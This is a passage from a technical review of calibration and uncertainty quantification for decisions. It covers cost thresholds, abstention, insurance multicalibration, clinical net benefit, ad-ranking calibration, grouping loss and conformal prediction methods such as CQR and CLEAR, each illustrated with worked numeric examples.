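*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for yes-or-no decisions in general. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the version for cases where correct decisions have values of their own. If Uᵢⱼ is the value of decision i (1 for treating, 0 for not treating) when the outcome is j, the threshold is (U₀₀ − U₁₀)/(U₀₀ − U₁₀ + U₁₁ − U₀₁).

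Suppose a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 4, so the threshold for treatment is a risk of 1/5, or 20%. A patient with a true risk of 30% should be treated, because the expected cost is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with treatment and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 without it. A model that halves every risk ranks all patients perfectly, but it gives this patient 15%, so a doctor who follows the threshold withholds treatment. The same happens to every patient whose true risk is between 20% and 40%, while all other patients still get the right decision. The extra expected cost of wrongly withholding treatment at true risk p is 5(p − 0.2), which is 0.5 for the patient at 30% and almost 1 for someone just under 40%.

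Moving the cutoff to 10% would solve this problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that some cutoff on the uncorrected scores removes the entire loss due to miscalibration, as long as the observed rate never falls when the stated risk rises. But that cutoff, which again takes labelled cases to find, is right for only one ratio of costs. Someone who listed the right cutoff for every ratio would have the calibration curve, which gives the observed rate at each stated risk, and could use it to correct the probabilities directly. So a hospital that makes one decision at fixed costs can manage with a ranking and a tuned cutoff, but the developer of a risk calculator for many doctors, whose patients and priorities differ, can't tune a cutoff for each of them.

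### Abstaining at a fixed price

The same comparison determines when a model should hand a case to a person. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the cutoff on the probability of error is c. For a yes-or-no question where p is the probability of yes, this gives Chow's rule, from 1970: answer yes when p > 1 − c, answer no when p < c, and otherwise abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on where p falls relative to these two cutoffs. With c = 0.2, any p above 0.8 gets a yes, so it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96. The probability estimates therefore have to be right at the two cutoffs, but elsewhere they only have to be on the correct side.

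*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* shows that other kinds of prediction require comparing the expected loss with the penalty for abstaining. When the loss is the squared error and the prediction is the mean, the expected loss is the variance, so Schneider and colleagues have the model answer when its predictive variance is at most the penalty.

The four inputs from the first section have true variances of 1, 4, 9 and 16. If abstaining costs 5, the best policy answers on the first two inputs and abstains on the others, for an average cost of (1 + 4 + 5 + 5)/4 = 3.75. Model A, which halves every standard deviation, gives variances of 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. These are all below 5, so it never abstains, and its average cost is 7.5. Model B gives a variance of 7.5 for every input, so it always abstains, and its average cost is 5. Model A therefore does worse than Model B, even though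 A ranks the inputs perfectly and B doesn't rank them at all. Doubling A's standard deviations would lower its average cost to 3.75.

### Adding up risks

The expected total of many losses is the sum of the expected losses, even when the losses depend on one another. A forecast of the total is therefore right on average whenever the individual forecasts have the right mean. Suppose 100 patients are waiting in an emergency department and 30% of such patients are admitted. A model that assigns each of them a 30% probability correctly predicts 30 admissions, but a model that ranks them perfectly and halves each probability predicts 15.

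*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* argues that bed planners care less about any one patient's probability of admission than about how many patients to plan for. They also need a distribution for that number, which must include people who have yet to arrive. The expected total is not enough, because a hospital that expects 30 patients and prepares exactly 30 beds will run short on many days.

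The variance of the total is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + the sum of the covariances between different patients.

If the 100 admissions are independent, the variance is 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 and the standard deviation is 4.6, so about 39 beds suffice 97.5% of the time. If every pair of admissions instead has a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because an infection is going round, there are so many pairs that the standard deviation rises to 11.2. The hospital then needs about 52 beds to be equally safe. Every patient's 30% is still calibrated and the expected total is still 30. Neither a better scale nor a better ranking of individual patients would reveal the problem, because neither shows how their outcomes are correlated.

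A correct average is also not enough when losses grow out of proportion to the error. Suppose a contract pays a penalty only when a prediction is off by more than 10. Over the four inputs, this happens about once in 300 predictions, almost always at input 4. Model B has the correct average variance but implies a rate of once in 3,800, so a reserve based on it would be too small by a factor of nearly 13. Model A gives the correct rate once its standard deviations are doubled. Estimating this kind of penalty requires the right scale at the inputs where large errors occur, which a constant forecast can't provide.

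### Premiums that pay for themselves

*Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) orders the degrees of correctness that insurers distinguish from weakest to strongest. Under global unbiasedness, premiums match claims over the whole portfolio. Under auto-calibration, they match within each group of people who pay the same premium, and under strong calibration, they match for every risk profile. Auto-calibration is the ordinary calibration condition with premiums in place of probabilities. The paper treats it as a minimal requirement for pricing because it makes each price group self-financing on average. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, note that premiums from boosted trees and neural networks can differ substantially from claim totals. They argue that auto-calibration prevents subsidies between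 policyholders, which helps prevent adverse selection, where overcharged customers leave and undercharged ones stay.

That is true between groups who pay different premiums, but it does not cover differences within a group. Suppose 1,000 drivers all pay 200, and half have expected claims of 100 while the other half have expected claims of 300. The portfolio balances, and since everyone pays the same premium, it is also auto-calibrated. If a rival offers the safer half a premium of 120 and they leave, the insurer has 500 drivers who pay 200 and cost 300, and it loses 50,000 a year. Its prices had the correct scale, but it lost money because it charged both groups the same premium.

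Denuit and colleagues therefore study a stricter condition, multicalibration, which requires the balance to hold inside each group s of a chosen feature S as well. If π(X) is the premium for someone with features X, and Y is the cost of their claims, the condition is

E[Y | π(X) = p, S = s] = p for every p and s.

They are mainly interested in fairness with respect to features such as health or disability status. Under this condition, people who pay the same premium have the same expected payout, whichever group they belong to. To meet it, an insurer generally has to use the feature when setting prices. Insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women alike since December 2012, so they cannot meet the condition for gender unless men and women who pay the same premium have the same expected claims.

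### Measuring the average error with the wrong scale

Someone who wants an average doesn't always have to add up a model's own numbers. If labels are available at a price, they can measure the average error directly, and here a badly scaled uncertainty is still useful. The method, called active testing, labels doubtful inputs more often and then gives each of them less weight. In its simplest form, a tester draws M inputs from a pool of N, picking input i with probability qᵢ each time, and divides its loss ℓᵢ by Nqᵢ:

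estimated average loss = (1/M) Σ ℓᵢ / (Nqᵢ), summed over the inputs drawn.

Inputs that come up twice as often count half as much, so the estimate is right on average as long as no qᵢ is zero.

Suppose the squared errors on the four inputs are 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the tester can label only one input. If the sampling probabilities are proportional to Model A's variances, they are 1/30, 4/30, 9/30 and 16/30. Those variances are too small by a factor of four, but the factor cancels, and every draw gives an estimate of exactly 7.5. Model B leads to uniform sampling, so the estimate is 1, 4, 9 or 16. Even a model that ranks the inputs backwards, with probabilities of 16/30, 9/30, 4/30 and 1/30, gives 7.5 on average, but its individual estimates range from 0.47 to 120.

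Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use a version that never labels an input twice and prove that it stays unbiased for any valid sampling probabilities. They also bring in a strong off-the-shelf model that guesses every label in the pool. From each true loss ℓᵢ they subtract part of the amount by which the loss computed from the guessed label, ℓ̃ᵢ, differs from its average R̃:

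ℓᵢ − λ(ℓ̃ᵢ − R̃).

The subtracted terms sum to zero over the pool, so subtracting them doesn't change the average for any fixed λ. If the guesses are good, the remaining values vary less, which makes the estimate steadier.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials with 500 labels each on four regression datasets and two image collections. On the images, ordinary active testing did worse than picking inputs at random, because the model used to choose the inputs predicted the losses poorly and the weights magnified the noise. The new method did about as well as random sampling in one setting and better in all the others.

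This is an exception to the claim that averages need correct scale, and it is broader than the case for ranking requires, since the estimate holds even when the ranking is wrong. But the estimate relies on labels in place of correct scale, and an insurer has to set premiums before any claims exist. An estimate of the average error over a pool also doesn't tell a doctor whether the next patient's risk is above 20%.

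### What medical studies measure

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined 32 performance measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, the model's AUROC was 0.91. There were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, so its probabilities added up to about 353.

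Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, because AUROC depends only on order, but every woman's probability would then be too low to justify advanced surgery, however high her actual risk.

To see whether a model improves decisions, the researchers recommend net benefit. At a decision threshold t, with TP true positives and FP false positives among N patients, it is

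net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

The cost threshold sets the last factor. Operating at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, so each false positive counts for one-ninth of a true positive. ADNEX gave 578 of the 894 women a risk above 10%, and 414 of them had cancer while 164 did not. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. The net benefit would be 0.43 if everyone had advanced surgery and 0 if no one did. A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both alternatives throughout that range, although its probabilities were too low.

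The same data show roughly how much the wrong scale cost. If an unnecessary advanced operation counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 9, operating on everyone costs 0.51 per woman. Using ADNEX with the 10% cutoff led to 164 unnecessary operations and 20 missed cancers among 894 women, a cost of (164 + 9 × 20)/894 = 0.38 per woman. The best cutoff on ADNEX's uncorrected probabilities was 6%, which lowers the cost to 0.35, though this figure is slightly optimistic because the same women were used to choose and test the cutoff. Most of the gain came from the model's ability to separate women with cancer from those without, and correcting the scale could add a smaller gain. If the probabilities had been a hundred times too small, the split between these two gains would have been very different.

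In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, Van Calster and colleagues conclude that every study should report AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, a review of models for cancer that has spread from the bowel to the liver, found that 70 studies reported AUROC, but 30 studies (42%) did not report calibration and only 12 included a decision curve. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for cardiologists, similarly criticizes accuracy, sensitivity and related measures because they give no information about calibration, even where doctors need absolute risks.

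Good calibration doesn't guarantee good care either. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients while its discrimination or calibration after deployment looks good, because its predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a model predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have saved some of them, the deaths will make the prediction look correct. A cost threshold assumes that p describes the patient's condition and that someone knows what the treatment does, but good calibration doesn't show that either assumption holds.

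### Ranking models in advertising and search

Search engines and advertising platforms train many of their models to rank items, with nothing in training to fix the scale of the scores. A common method turns the scores sᵢ of the items on a page into choice probabilities, exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ), and trains the model to give a high probability to the item the user picked. Adding 10 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the training loss doesn't change, and a score of 3 has no meaning outside its own page.

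Yan and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 and called it scale calibration. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) adds that the scores can drift without limit as training continues. The paper describes a way to train one model for both order and scale. In a test on YouTube Search, this improved both the ranking and the accuracy of the click predictions, so the two aims need not compete.

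Advertising platforms need more than the correct order of click probabilities because they multiply those probabilities by bids. Suppose one advertiser offers $2.00 per click for an ad with a 1% chance of a click, and another offers $0.50 for an ad with a 5% chance. The first ad is worth 2 cents per showing on average and the second 2.5 cents, so the second should win. If the model adds two percentage points to both probabilities, their order stays the same, but the values become 6 cents and 3.5 cents and the wrong ad wins. Multiplying both probabilities by the same positive constant would not change the winner. Choosing the winner therefore requires correct ratios between probabilities, while applying a minimum quality threshold or forecasting revenue requires correct absolute values.

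More recent work mostly keeps the ranking model and converts its scores afterwards. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) and *MLPlatt* (2026) both do this. *MLPlatt* turns the scores into click probabilities without changing the order. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) reports that the site's search system has a separate calibration layer, and that ranking scores are often miscalibrated because of the training losses and because models are trained on a sample of the data. For example, if engineers keep every click but only a tenth of the results that nobody clicked, an item with a true click rate of 1% has a rate of 9.2% in the training data.

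The best evidence that scale matters in operation comes from Microsoft's advertising business. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a model that estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search. The labels came from human-defined relevance criteria rather than clicks, so the researchers could check ads that no user ever saw. The model's scores were initially well calibrated, with an ECE of 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points in two regions. After a filter removed some of the ads, the scores of the remaining ads were unchanged, but their ECE just before the auction was 7.8 and 8.1 points.

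The cause is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a group of ads all have a score of 60%, and the score is calibrated because half of them have an 80% chance of being relevant and half have a 40% chance. If the filter keeps a quarter of the first half and three-quarters of the second, only 50% of the survivors are relevant, and the score of 60% is now too high. In general, with Y = 1 for a relevant ad, A = 1 for one that passes the filter, and S for the score,

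E[Y − S | S, A = 1] = E[Y − S | S] + Cov(Y, A | S) / P(A = 1 | S).

A filter that uses only the score leaves the last term at zero, so accepting predictions above a confidence threshold, as in selective prediction, does not harm calibration. A filter that uses other information about relevance can harm it. At Microsoft, differences among ads with similar scores accounted for nearly all of the overstatement.

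Somani and colleagues corrected the scores just before the auction, with a monotone map fitted to about 500,000 labelled ads that had passed the filter. In a 20-day randomized test, ECE just before the auction fell by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system showed ads 3.1% and 9.2% less often, mainly because irrelevant ones no longer passed the quality threshold. Users clicked on a larger share of the ads they saw, and fewer returned at once to the results page. Revenue did not change measurably. A monotone map never reverses the order of two scores, so the improvement came from the change in their values.

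### When the same score hides different risks

The filter could do its damage only because ads with the same score differed in their true relevance. Calibration permits this, since it constrains only the average at each score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a cancer model whose 60% is correct on average, although some of the patients who receive it certainly have cancer and others have a risk of only 20%. They study the resulting loss, known as the grouping loss. For squared error and a yes-or-no outcome, the grouping loss at score p is the variance of the true probabilities f*(X) among inputs with that score:

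GL(p) = Var[f*(X) | f(X) = p].

As with Model B, recalibration that uses only the score cannot reduce grouping loss. Reducing it requires separating patients who share a score but differ in risk, which is a matter of ranking. A model that scored every higher-risk patient above every lower-risk one would have no grouping loss.

Failing to separate high-risk from low-risk patients can add as much to the average cost as a wrong scale. Suppose the stated risk of 30% is calibrated, but half the patients have a risk of 5% and half 55%. If treating a healthy patient costs 1 and leaving a sick one untreated costs 4, the rule treats everyone, at an average cost of 0.7. A doctor who could tell the two halves apart would treat only the second. The average cost would be 0.2 in the first half and 0.45 in the second, or 0.325 overall. The calibrated model therefore adds 0.375 per patient, compared with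 0.5 for the model that halved a true 30%.

The size of the grouping loss doesn't settle how much it costs, because differences in risk matter only when they cross the threshold. In their 2025 paper, Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive limits instead. If c is the observed rate at a score, t the threshold and U the sum of the two costs, the avoidable cost is at most

(U/2) × (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

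In the example, GL is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the limit is 0.42. The bound is highest when c equals t, so grouping loss does the most harm to patients whose calibrated risk is closest to the threshold, where the decision is already hardest.

To detect grouping loss in real models, the 2022 paper divides inputs with similar scores into regions and compares how often the model is right in each. This gives only a lower bound, because it misses differences within a region. Fifteen image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs showed little or no grouping loss on more such photographs. On paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects, most of them had substantial grouping loss, which remained after recalibration. After recalibration, one network, ConvNeXt, was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. A language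 model that sorted questions by topic also showed clear grouping loss on five topics it had not trained on, and no sign of it on the five it had.

The 2025 paper compares the two repairs on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained models, 14 datasets and thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Isotonic regression, a simple recalibration method that fits a non-decreasing curve to the scores, improved decisions more than any of the newer recalibration methods did. Retraining the network's last layer, or training a second model on the network's inputs and outputs together, did better still, because both can separate texts that had received the same score. But the version that used the most computing used about ten million times as much as isotonic regression.

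## The case for intervals with guaranteed coverage

An insurer or a doctor who needs uncertainty estimates of the right size can get them without relying on the model's own. Anyone with held-out labelled cases can measure the model's errors on them and use those errors to set the scale of its intervals. Conformal prediction is the main method of this kind, and its intervals contain the truth at the chosen rate on average, however poor the model is. The intervals are narrower when the model's relative uncertainty is good.

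Older prediction bands typically multiplied an estimated standard deviation by a normal quantile such as 1.96. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012) points out that none of these methods guaranteed coverage in finite samples without assumptions about the distribution.

### Setting the width from held-out errors

The usual version is split conformal prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a basic form in which every interval has the same width, and note that it can include a local estimate of scale. When that estimate is the model's stated standard deviation s(x), the steps are:

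1. Train the model on one part of the data, so that it gives a prediction f̂(x) and a standard deviation s(x).
2. For each of n held-out cases, divide the size of the error by the stated standard deviation: Rᵢ = |yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)| / s(xᵢ).
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the permitted miss rate. Call this score q.
4. For a new input x, report the interval f̂(x) ± q s(x).

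For 95% intervals and 99 held-out cases, k is 95. With fewer than 19 cases, k is larger than the number of cases, so the only interval with the guarantee is infinitely wide.

The new outcome falls inside its interval exactly when its score is at most q. If the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When no scores tie, the rounding adds at most 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. This proof does not require normal errors or a good s(x).

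Multiplying every stated standard deviation by a constant c > 0 changes nothing. Each score becomes Rᵢ/c, the order of the scores stays the same, and q becomes q/c. The new half-width is

(q/c) × c s(x) = q s(x).

A model whose numbers are a hundred times too small therefore gets exactly the same intervals as one whose numbers are right.

The 95% coverage is an average over possible held-out samples as well as new cases, and Azizi and colleagues warn that the intervals will be too narrow if the held-out sample happens to have small errors. With 99 held-out cases and no ties, coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, and it falls below 90% for about one sample in 40. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points.

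### What good relative uncertainty earns

In the four-input example, Model A reports half the true standard deviation for each input, and Model B reports 2.74 for every input. The table shows their 95% intervals when held-out cases are plentiful. The last row is for the model from the first section that mistakenly reports variances of 1, 4, 9 and 16 as standard deviations.

| | Half-width at inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean half-width | Coverage at inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 |
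|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.96, 3.92, 5.88, 7.84 | 4.90 | 95% at each |
| Model B | 5.83 at each | 5.83 | 100%, 99.6%, 94.8%, 85.5% |
| Variances reported as standard deviations | 1.3, 5.2, 11.8, 20.9 | 9.8 | 81%, 99%, 100%, 100% |

Model A's factor q is 3.92, twice the usual 1.96, which cancels the halving. All three models meet the guarantee because it applies only to average coverage.

The last row shows that ranking is not always enough. That model ranks the four inputs perfectly, yet its intervals are twice as wide as Model A's and wider than those of Model B, which cannot rank them at all. Conformal prediction with a single factor corrects the overall size of the uncertainty estimates but keeps the ratios between them, so those ratios have to be right too.

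### Coverage for each patient

Average coverage is a weak promise to any one person. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10–15 mmHg. If these ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25. This would happen if under-25s were 4% of patients and the ranges held for 99% of everyone else. In symbols, average coverage requires

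P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

while conditional coverage requires

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee the second condition from a finite sample for every possible distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, any method with that guarantee produces intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input whose exact value has zero probability, which means almost every input when a feature is continuous.

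Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution. Take an input x and any outcome y*, however absurd, and imagine a second world that differs from ours only in a tiny region around x, where the outcome is always y*. If a share ε of all cases falls in that region, a sample of n cases has at most an nε chance of containing any of them, so the method produces nearly the same intervals in both worlds. In the second world, the interval at x must contain y* at least 95% of the time to meet the guarantee, so in ours it must contain y* at least 95% − nε of the time. Since ε can be as small as we like and y* can be any number, the interval must contain each number at least about 95% of the time. A method can meet this condition by reporting the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

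The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur, such as the four in the example. With enough held-out cases for each input, one could find a separate q for each and turn Model B's intervals into Model A's. The labels would then supply the relative uncertainty that Model B lacks, but this would require at least 19 cases per input, and in practice many more.

One compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to use 99.5% intervals. They miss 0.5% of outcomes overall, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, that group's miss rate would be 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, when the features are continuous, no method with this guarantee can do meaningfully better. If errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% ones.

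The compromise fails because it applies to every conceivable group, including strange collections of dissimilar patients. Guarantees become practical when someone names the groups in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute the half-width each group needs and give each input the largest half-width among its groups. This works well if the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of held-out cases. In high dimensions, even the collection of groups formed by dividing patients with a plane can be too complex. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about the conditional mean and median.

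Grouping cases by stated uncertainty can make a model look safer than it is for particular kinds of input. In *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2023) examined predicted molecular energies whose uncertainties had been corrected by isotonic regression. He split the test molecules into 100 groups and counted the groups in which the squared errors agreed with the stated uncertainties. Allowing for chance, the share was between 73% and 89% when he grouped molecules by stated uncertainty, but between 52% and 71% when he grouped them by mass. Correct uncertainties would have given 90% to 100% either way. Pernot tested variances rather than intervals, but the same problem affects intervals because two molecules with equal stated uncertainty can differ in how wrong the model is about them.

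### Adding a constant instead of multiplying

Although nobody can guarantee conditional coverage in general, a model that learns how the spread of outcomes varies can come close. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts from a model that estimates the two ends of the interval directly, which for 95% intervals are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, l(x) and u(x). The model is trained with the pinball loss, also called the quantile loss, which multiplies the size of the error by τ when the outcome is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ = 0.975, the loss for estimating too low is 39 times the loss for estimating too high by the same amount, so the estimate that minimizes the expected loss is the value that the outcome exceeds only 2.5% of the time.

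Such estimates adapt to the input, but they come with no guarantee in finite samples, and the researchers found that neural networks' intervals could fall well short of the target. They therefore score each held-out case by

Eᵢ = max(l(xᵢ) − yᵢ, yᵢ − u(xᵢ)).

The score is the distance by which the outcome misses the interval, or a negative number if the outcome falls inside. Both ends of the interval move by the k-th smallest score, Q, which is the same for every x, to give [l(x) − Q, u(x) + Q]. If the original intervals were too wide, Q is negative and narrows them. The guarantee follows from the same argument about ranks.

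In a simulation with uneven noise and some outliers, Romano and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage, and all three methods they compared reached 91% to 92%. Intervals of constant width were 2.91 wide. Dividing the errors by a local estimate of their size reduced the average width only to 2.86, while conformalized quantile regression reduced it to 1.99. It also gave shorter intervals than its competitors across eleven real datasets. Conformal prediction gave the right average coverage in every case, so the narrower intervals came from better estimates of how the spread varies.

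*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) adds a theoretical reason. If the quantile estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, and some further assumptions hold, the intervals approach the narrowest ones with conditional coverage. Constant-width intervals generally don't when the noise varies, even if the predictions become perfect. This is compatible with the impossibility result, which concerns finite samples and makes no assumptions about the data.

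Adding a constant preserves the differences between widths but changes their ratios, so it can make a model worse if its ratios were right. Model A's nominal 95% intervals have half-widths of 0.98, 1.96, 2.94 and 3.92. Reaching 95% average coverage takes an extra 2.53 on each side. The mean half-width is then 4.98, close to the 4.90 from multiplying, but coverage is almost 100% at input 1 and only 89% at input 4. The result also depends on the original scale. If Model A's half-widths were a hundred times smaller, the added constant would be so much larger than they are that the intervals would be practically the same as Model B's. Conformalized quantile regression usually avoids this because its training loss pushes the two ends of the interval toward the right scale, so only a small correction is needed.

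### Separate factors for noise and lack of data

Quantile regression learns the noise in the outcomes, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Where training data are sparse, its estimates become unreliable without becoming wider. An ensemble has the opposite weakness. Its members disagree where data are sparse, but they agree where data are plentiful, however noisy the outcomes are. Azizi and colleagues designed CLEAR to combine the two:

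f̂(x) ± [γ₁ × aleatoric(x) + γ₂ × epistemic(x)].

The interval can be wider on one side of the prediction than on the other. The researchers estimate the epistemic part by refitting the best of several models on 100 resampled copies of the training data and measuring how far the predictions spread. They estimate the aleatoric part by fitting quantile regression to the residuals, the errors that remain after the ensemble's prediction. A bad fit to the residuals at worst makes the estimated noise the same everywhere, whereas fitting quantiles of the outcome itself badly can severely distort the estimate.

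They choose the two factors through the ratio λ = γ₂/γ₁. For each of about 4,000 values of λ between 0 and 100, they find the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on held-out data. They then keep the λ with the lowest quantile loss. A single factor could not repair a model that understates noise and overstates disagreement, because enlarging one would enlarge the other. (Changing λ can also change which inputs count as most uncertain, unlike rescaling the total.)

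The main test used 17 regression datasets, ten random splits of each, and 95% intervals. The researchers compared widths after scaling each method's intervals to the same coverage on the test data. Conformalized quantile regression, averaged over resampled data, gave intervals 28.3% wider than CLEAR's on average, and the calibrated ensemble's were 17.5% wider.

A third baseline, quantile regression fitted to residuals without the epistemic part, gave intervals only 3% wider than CLEAR's. Most of CLEAR's advantage over ordinary quantile regression therefore came from fitting residuals, which doesn't require a second factor. The baseline's quantile loss was 9.4% higher, however, so including the epistemic part still helped. It is less clear whether the two parts need carefully tuned weights. In a version of the experiment whose ensemble predicted means, adding the parts in equal proportion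 and rescaling the total gave an interval score within about 2% of CLEAR's on most datasets, but about 10% worse on Miami house prices and 12% worse on naval propulsion data.

CLEAR also worked with neural networks. Combining a deep ensemble with a network that estimates many quantiles at once reduced the average interval width by 28.6% compared with the ensemble alone and by 13.4% compared with the quantile network alone.

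The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to these main experiments, because the same held-out data were used to choose λ and to set γ₁. In a stricter variant, Azizi and colleagues chose λ on half of those data and set γ₁ on the other half. The proof then applies, because λ is fixed before the second half is used. Coverage was between 95% and 97% on every dataset. The intervals were less than 3% wider than in the main experiments on 13 datasets and about 4% to 13% wider on the other four. The researchers still recommend reusing the data, because this leaves more cases for both steps.

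In a case study on house prices in Ames, Iowa, the weights change with the data. The dataset covers 2,930 properties sold between 2006 and 2010, with about 80 features. Keeping only two features leaves more variation in price that the model's inputs can't explain. Keeping all the features but discarding training data increases the uncertainty in the model's estimates instead. The target coverage was 90%, and each cell gives the average interval width in dollars, followed by the actual coverage.

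| Training data | Ensemble | Conformalized quantile regression | CLEAR | CLEAR's λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 107,880 (87%) | 104,741 (90%) | 95,177 (89%) | 0.64 |
| All features | 57,594 (89%) | 62,398 (88%) | 55,910 (88%) | 14.45 |
| All features, 50% of the data | 56,716 (87%) | 68,855 (90%) | 57,125 (88%) | 17.97 |
| All features, 20% of the data | 58,574 (87%) | 72,884 (90%) | 59,290 (88%) | 100 |

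With two features, the epistemic part of CLEAR's intervals was only 0.03 times as wide as the aleatoric part. With all features and a fifth of the data, it was 250 times as wide, and λ had reached the top of its permitted range. CLEAR was then nearly identical to the ensemble, with a quantile loss of 2,024 compared with the ensemble's 2,026. CLEAR beat both baselines by a clear margin only with two features. In the other rows, its main benefit was that nobody had to know beforehand which baseline would do better.

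### Why the narrowest intervals are the wrong target

In the four-input example, the intervals with the smallest average width covered the hardest input too rarely. This happens because widening an interval by one unit captures more outcomes where errors are small and concentrated than where they are widely spread.

Azizi and colleagues construct an extreme case. Two inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 2 are equally common, and a third, with a standard deviation of 11, comes up once in 19 cases. Intervals that cover each input 90% of the time have an average width of 6.58. A method can game a target of 90% overall coverage by giving the third input an interval of zero width and covering the other two 95% of the time on average. This reduces the average width to 5.49 but leaves the riskiest cases unprotected.

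CLEAR therefore chooses λ by quantile loss, which is the interval score times a constant. The true quantiles minimize this loss in expectation. Average width is still a reasonable way to compare methods not tuned to exploit it, and in the 17-dataset test, width and quantile loss mostly agreed.

### When the data change

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which fails whenever new cases differ systematically from the held-out ones. Azizi and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic in many applications because people train models on past data and use them on future data.

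Good relative uncertainty protects average coverage when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose input 4 comes to make up 70% of cases and the others 10% each. Model B's coverage falls from 95% to 89%, while Model A's stays at 95% because it is 95% at every input. In one of the simulations by Azizi and colleagues, constant-width intervals with a 90% target covered at most about 70% of outcomes at inputs more than two standard deviations from the centre. Only about 5% of the training inputs were that far out, so the shortfall hardly lowered average coverage, but it would lower it substantially if such inputs became common.

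No ranking helps if the errors grow. If every error doubles, Model A's coverage drops to 67% at every input, and the user can't detect this from the inputs alone. Fresh labels would reveal the drop and let the user recompute q, but until they arrive, the 95% figure describes only past data.

The Ames study is a mild test of this, because its training and test houses come from different periods. CLEAR's coverage was 88% or 89% against a target of 90%. In Azizi and colleagues' results, conformalized quantile regression reached 90% in three of the four cases and matched CLEAR in the other, although they write that CLEAR beat the conformal baselines on average coverage here. The simulations are better evidence of CLEAR's robustness, because its coverage stayed close to the target far from the data. It has no formal guarantee under such shifts either.

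### What an interval offers someone with costs

Coverage treats every miss alike, but a flood that rises slightly above a dam does much less damage than one that rises far above it. An interval can still lead to a good decision if the costs determine its level. Suppose each unit of shortfall costs a and each unit of excess costs b. Preparing for one more unit wastes b if the outcome turns out lower and saves a if it turns out higher. The two balance at the level that the outcome stays below with probability

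a / (a + b).

If a shortfall costs 39 times as much as an excess, the right level to prepare for is the 97.5% quantile, which is the upper end of a 95% interval with equal tails. If a shortfall costs four times as much, the right level is the 80% quantile, and preparing for the top of the 95% interval would waste money. When only one end of the interval matters, a variant by Romano and colleagues sets the two ends separately, so that each has its own guarantee.

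Model A's and Model B's intervals have the same average coverage, but Model B's lead to worse decisions of this kind. At the 39-to-1 ratio, preparing for the upper ends of Model A's intervals costs an average of 5.85b per case more than perfect foresight would. For Model B's intervals, the average is 7.43b, which is 27% higher. More than half of the difference comes from input 1, where Model B's upper end is far higher than needed, and about a quarter comes from input 4, where it is too low.

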